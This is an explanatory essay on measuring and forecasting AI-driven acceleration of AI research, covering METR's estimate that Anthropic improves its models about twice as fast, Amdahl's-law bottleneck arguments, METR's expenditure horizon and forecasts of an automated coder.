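For that assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were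 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated

acceleration = (rate of improvement since October 2025) / (rate from March 2024 to October 2025),

and got 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 23 months did before. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

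METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. An 80% share would mean that AI alone raised the rate to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times its old level. The guess is very uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in the same year without Claude, and METR thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic's position was close to METR's, although its public statement sounded more reassuring. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the company might plausibly have passed 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from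 one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and the report lists important evidence METR was not allowed to discuss. The report also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

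An estimate of the rate of improvement can't show whether Claude had any of the ideas. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by having Claude run experiments and fix pipelines while people supplied every new technique, or Claude could have supplied some of the techniques itself. A list of the changes that improved Anthropic's recent models, and who or what proposed each one, would help settle the question, but companies want to keep that kind of information from their competitors.

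## What the evidence implies for the speed of AI progress

Engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much a computer speeds up when one part gets faster. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much research work agents must take over to double a company's pace.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes a year, and AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f years and the faster part takes f/s, so the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of

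1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science in general, where the slow parts include building telescopes and proving that aircraft are safe. Two made-up cases show how it works for AI research. If agents do half of the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times.

If they do 80% of the work ten times as fast, it speeds up by

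1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times.

Even if agents finished their share of the work instantly, these figures would rise only to 2 and 5. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more by automating another kind of task than by improving agents at the tasks they already do. With agents that work ten times as fast as people, a company would have to hand over about 56% of the work to double its pace. At Anthropic, code review has already become one such bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

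The formula assumes that the people who used to do the automated work don't help with the rest. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets a laboratory move its budget to the tasks that remain slow. With bottlenecks as strong as in Amdahl's law, his result becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/√s)²,

where f is now a share of spending and s the gain in output per dollar. The two made-up cases then give 2.3 and 4.9. Jones cites earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field had bottlenecks of about this strength.

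Moving people to the slow tasks speeds up research only if they can do different useful work at the same time, because, as Epoch AI points out, two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one. The same is true of agents, and a company that runs a thousand of them will not get a thousand times the research.

### Why the speedrun's shares do not give f

In the nanoGPT speedrun, imported and adapted ideas account for about 86% of the progress. That is a share of the results, while f is a share of the time that the work takes. So the 86% can't be used as f to estimate that automating everything except invention could speed up research by as much as 1 / 0.14, or about 7 times.

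METR estimates that an imported change costs about two hours of work for each 1% of training time saved, and an invented one about eight times as much. Suppose that adapting an idea costs the same as importing one. Weighting the gains on the logarithmic scale by their cost gives invention's share of the effort as

(8 × 0.47) / (1.90 + 1.10 + 8 × 0.47) ≈ 56%.

That leaves an f of 44%, and the maximum speedup from automating the rest falls from 7 times to 1.8 times. If adapting an idea takes four times as long as importing one, f is about 63% and the maximum is 2.7 times. These figures are crude, but they show how far the two kinds of share can differ.

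METR's cost estimates support the same conclusion. Human work on the contest up to April 2026 was worth about $250,000, and the first $50,000 of work produced roughly three-quarters of the progress on the logarithmic scale. These figures exclude the research behind the imported ideas and the many jobs at an AI company that have no counterpart in the speedrun.

OpenAI's task success rates don't measure f either, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents. A company could estimate f by recording how many hours its staff spend on each of Epoch AI's sixty or so tasks, and doing so again as agents take over more of the tasks.

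### Four views of what limits progress

Disagreements about the speed of AI progress are mostly about which part of the work will stay slow once agents write the code.

#### Invention is the scarce input

Karpathy and Patel's argument in October 2025 relied on a version of the view that if new techniques drive progress and only people can find them, automating everything else brings a limited gain. The speedrun gives this view some support, because its later records relied more on invention and none of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

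In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) adds that software engineering is only one part of AI R&D and takes up a shrinking share of staff time at AI companies. He thinks agents could take many more years to master the messier parts.

A large, lasting acceleration at a company where people still supplied all the new techniques would count against this view. Anthropic may be an example, since METR estimates that its pace has doubled, but nobody outside the company can tell who had the ideas. One Anthropic employee says that people currently have the ideas and models test them about ten times as fast as before.

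#### Routine work produces most of the progress

Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. Anthropic warns against reading these speedups as gains in real training, since the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement.

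The company expects progress to accelerate even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Each researcher would spend most of the day setting directions while Claude did the rest, so the same staff could pursue many more projects.

The weak point of this view is that rare ideas can still contribute a great deal. On the speedrun, a single change, n-gram hints, made training six times as fast. Evidence against the view would include companies automating most of their coding and tuning without their models improving any faster, or a burst of progress that faded as agents ran out of published techniques to apply.

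#### Computing power for experiments is the limit

A company can't use an idea until it has tested it. OpenAI's published records from August include a small natural experiment. After new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement-learning runs on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

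If this view is right, agents that write code faster mainly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run, and choosing better experiments matters most. Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 would then be roughly as useful as having 2.3 times as many processors, at least on tasks like TasteVal's. The speedrun is a poor test of this view because its experiments take so little compute.

The view would be less plausible if a company's progress accelerated while its supply of processors and its choice of experiments stayed much the same, or if a company doubled its processors, changed nothing else and saw little benefit.

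#### Inventive ability will improve with the models

Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain jokes. OpenAI's mathematical results are the best evidence for this, because in less than a year they went from results closely related to human work to ideas that surprised specialists. If the same happens in machine learning, f will rise with each new model, and a limit calculated from today's f will soon be out of date.

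In Jones's model, the speed of progress depends heavily on how many research tasks AI can take over. If machines account for a third of research spending and AI becomes infinitely good at every task it can do, taking over a quarter of the tasks that people do now would make progress at most 4 times as fast. Taking over 90% would raise that limit to 225 times.

If several more generations of models kept improving on scored tasks but never proposed a new training method, even with enough processors and the freedom to redesign the model, that would be strong evidence against this view. If models kept scoring near chance on untested research proposals, that would be weaker evidence against it, because the experts who set the answers may be wrong.

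### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person. On the speedrun, the horizons ranged from zero for two older models to about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These horizons exist because agents make quick progress at first, then stall. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent easily picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, so running it twice does not double the harvest. It should also find fewer apples on a tree that another agent has already picked. By this account, each new model brings a burst of easy improvements, after which further progress requires people or a better model.

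A horizon of $3,300 does not mean that the agent saves $3,300. Suppose an agent cuts training time by 1% for $500 and then stalls. People would have charged about $2,500 for the same cut, so the company saves about $2,000. Since the agent has stalled, the company should then switch back to people. Some of the agents' gains were also of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

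METR thinks agents working alone had a minimal effect compared with the $250,000 of human work behind the contest. It did not test people and agents working together, which might produce better results than either alone, and several stronger models have come out since.

The measure will become less useful as agents improve. When an agent and a person progress at nearly the same rate, a small error in either curve greatly shifts the point where they cross. In a later post, METR also notes that an agent that beats people at every budget has no finite horizon. METR says that agents that did this across all of frontier AI R&D would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI R&D.

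### Whether small gains survive in large models

Forecasts based on the speedrun or nanochat assume that improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. The simplest model of progress makes the same assumption. If C is a model's capability, T the computing power used in training and A the quality of the algorithms, then

C = A × T,

and an algorithm that is twice as good doubles capability at any size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case that amounts to

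C = T × min(A, T).

With T at 10, in arbitrary units, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A again to 20 doesn't increase C until the company has more computing power. If real algorithms behave like this, even a large number of AI-made improvements would soon stop helping without new processors.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the progress to date depends on scale. Developers who kept training larger models gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those who kept their models small gained far less. An innovation that depends on scale may look modest in a small test, so researchers can't easily recognise it without spending a lot on a large one. An agent that tunes small models and selects only the best-performing changes for larger tests could discard the most important ideas.

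One reason for caution is that the dependence on scale may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges. Companies were buying more processors every year, so researchers had reason to develop methods that suited larger models, and they might find different ones if the supply stopped growing. Another reason is that the dependence is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute. Its main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise only b, which helps every model equally. Raising k would help large models more, but testing for this directly would require data on models of very different sizes.

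DeepSeek-V4's developers used Muon, an optimizer from a small contest, to train most of a far larger model, so techniques from such contests can transfer. But the advantage of optimizers like Muon seems to shrink as models grow.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the models that Anthropic sells, so a forecast based only on the 97% would have overestimated the agents' contribution.

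### Current forecasts

On 17 October 2025, Karpathy forecast that agents able to replace an employee would take a decade. When Patel asked what would take that long, he answered "Actually making it work", according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he considered his timelines five to ten times as pessimistic as many public predictions. Two months later, in a post that Wiblin quotes, he compared the new coding agents to a "powerful alien tool" but gave no new date. Good coding agents don't refute a forecast about replacing employees, but the intuition behind it had just failed badly for coding.

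OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the research intern, the researcher would set its own research questions, as Fortune explains. OpenAI is therefore betting that models will soon acquire the judgment that its staff still find lacking. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its target for the intern on time. It also expects overall progress to be slower than its figures on agent use suggest, and says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

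The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes a quantitative model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In a further update that summer, the AI Futures Project added a simple way to calculate the date. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put u at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months, and thought that the milestone corresponds to a u of about 20. The wait is then

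5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which points to spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be about two years longer. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would shorten it to 15 months.

Those surveys are unreliable, as METR's trial showed. Consistent exaggeration would distort the estimated doubling time much less than the estimated current speed-up, but respondents could also have exaggerated more as they grew more enthusiastic about agents. The group found that extrapolating from companies' revenue, or from the length of the tasks that agents can finish, gave similar dates. It concedes that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

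Kokotajlo's co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecasts were too confident. He lowered the probability it gave him of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Critics have asked whether such forecasts ignore the slowest step. One reply, in the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, is that the milestones already include it, because a superhuman coder has to beat every engineer at every engineering task, including the hardest to automate. This answers the objection for coding, but not for choosing research questions or waiting for experiments, which the AI Futures Project models separately. Its summer update also began to count the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better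 algorithms, which made a very fast acceleration less likely in its model. Halstead also allowed for unknown delays by requiring, in a quarter of his simulations, at least six months between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches the top experts at nearly all mental work.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and describes these guesses as unstable. The estimate rose alongside much higher expectations for AI performance on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need little originality.
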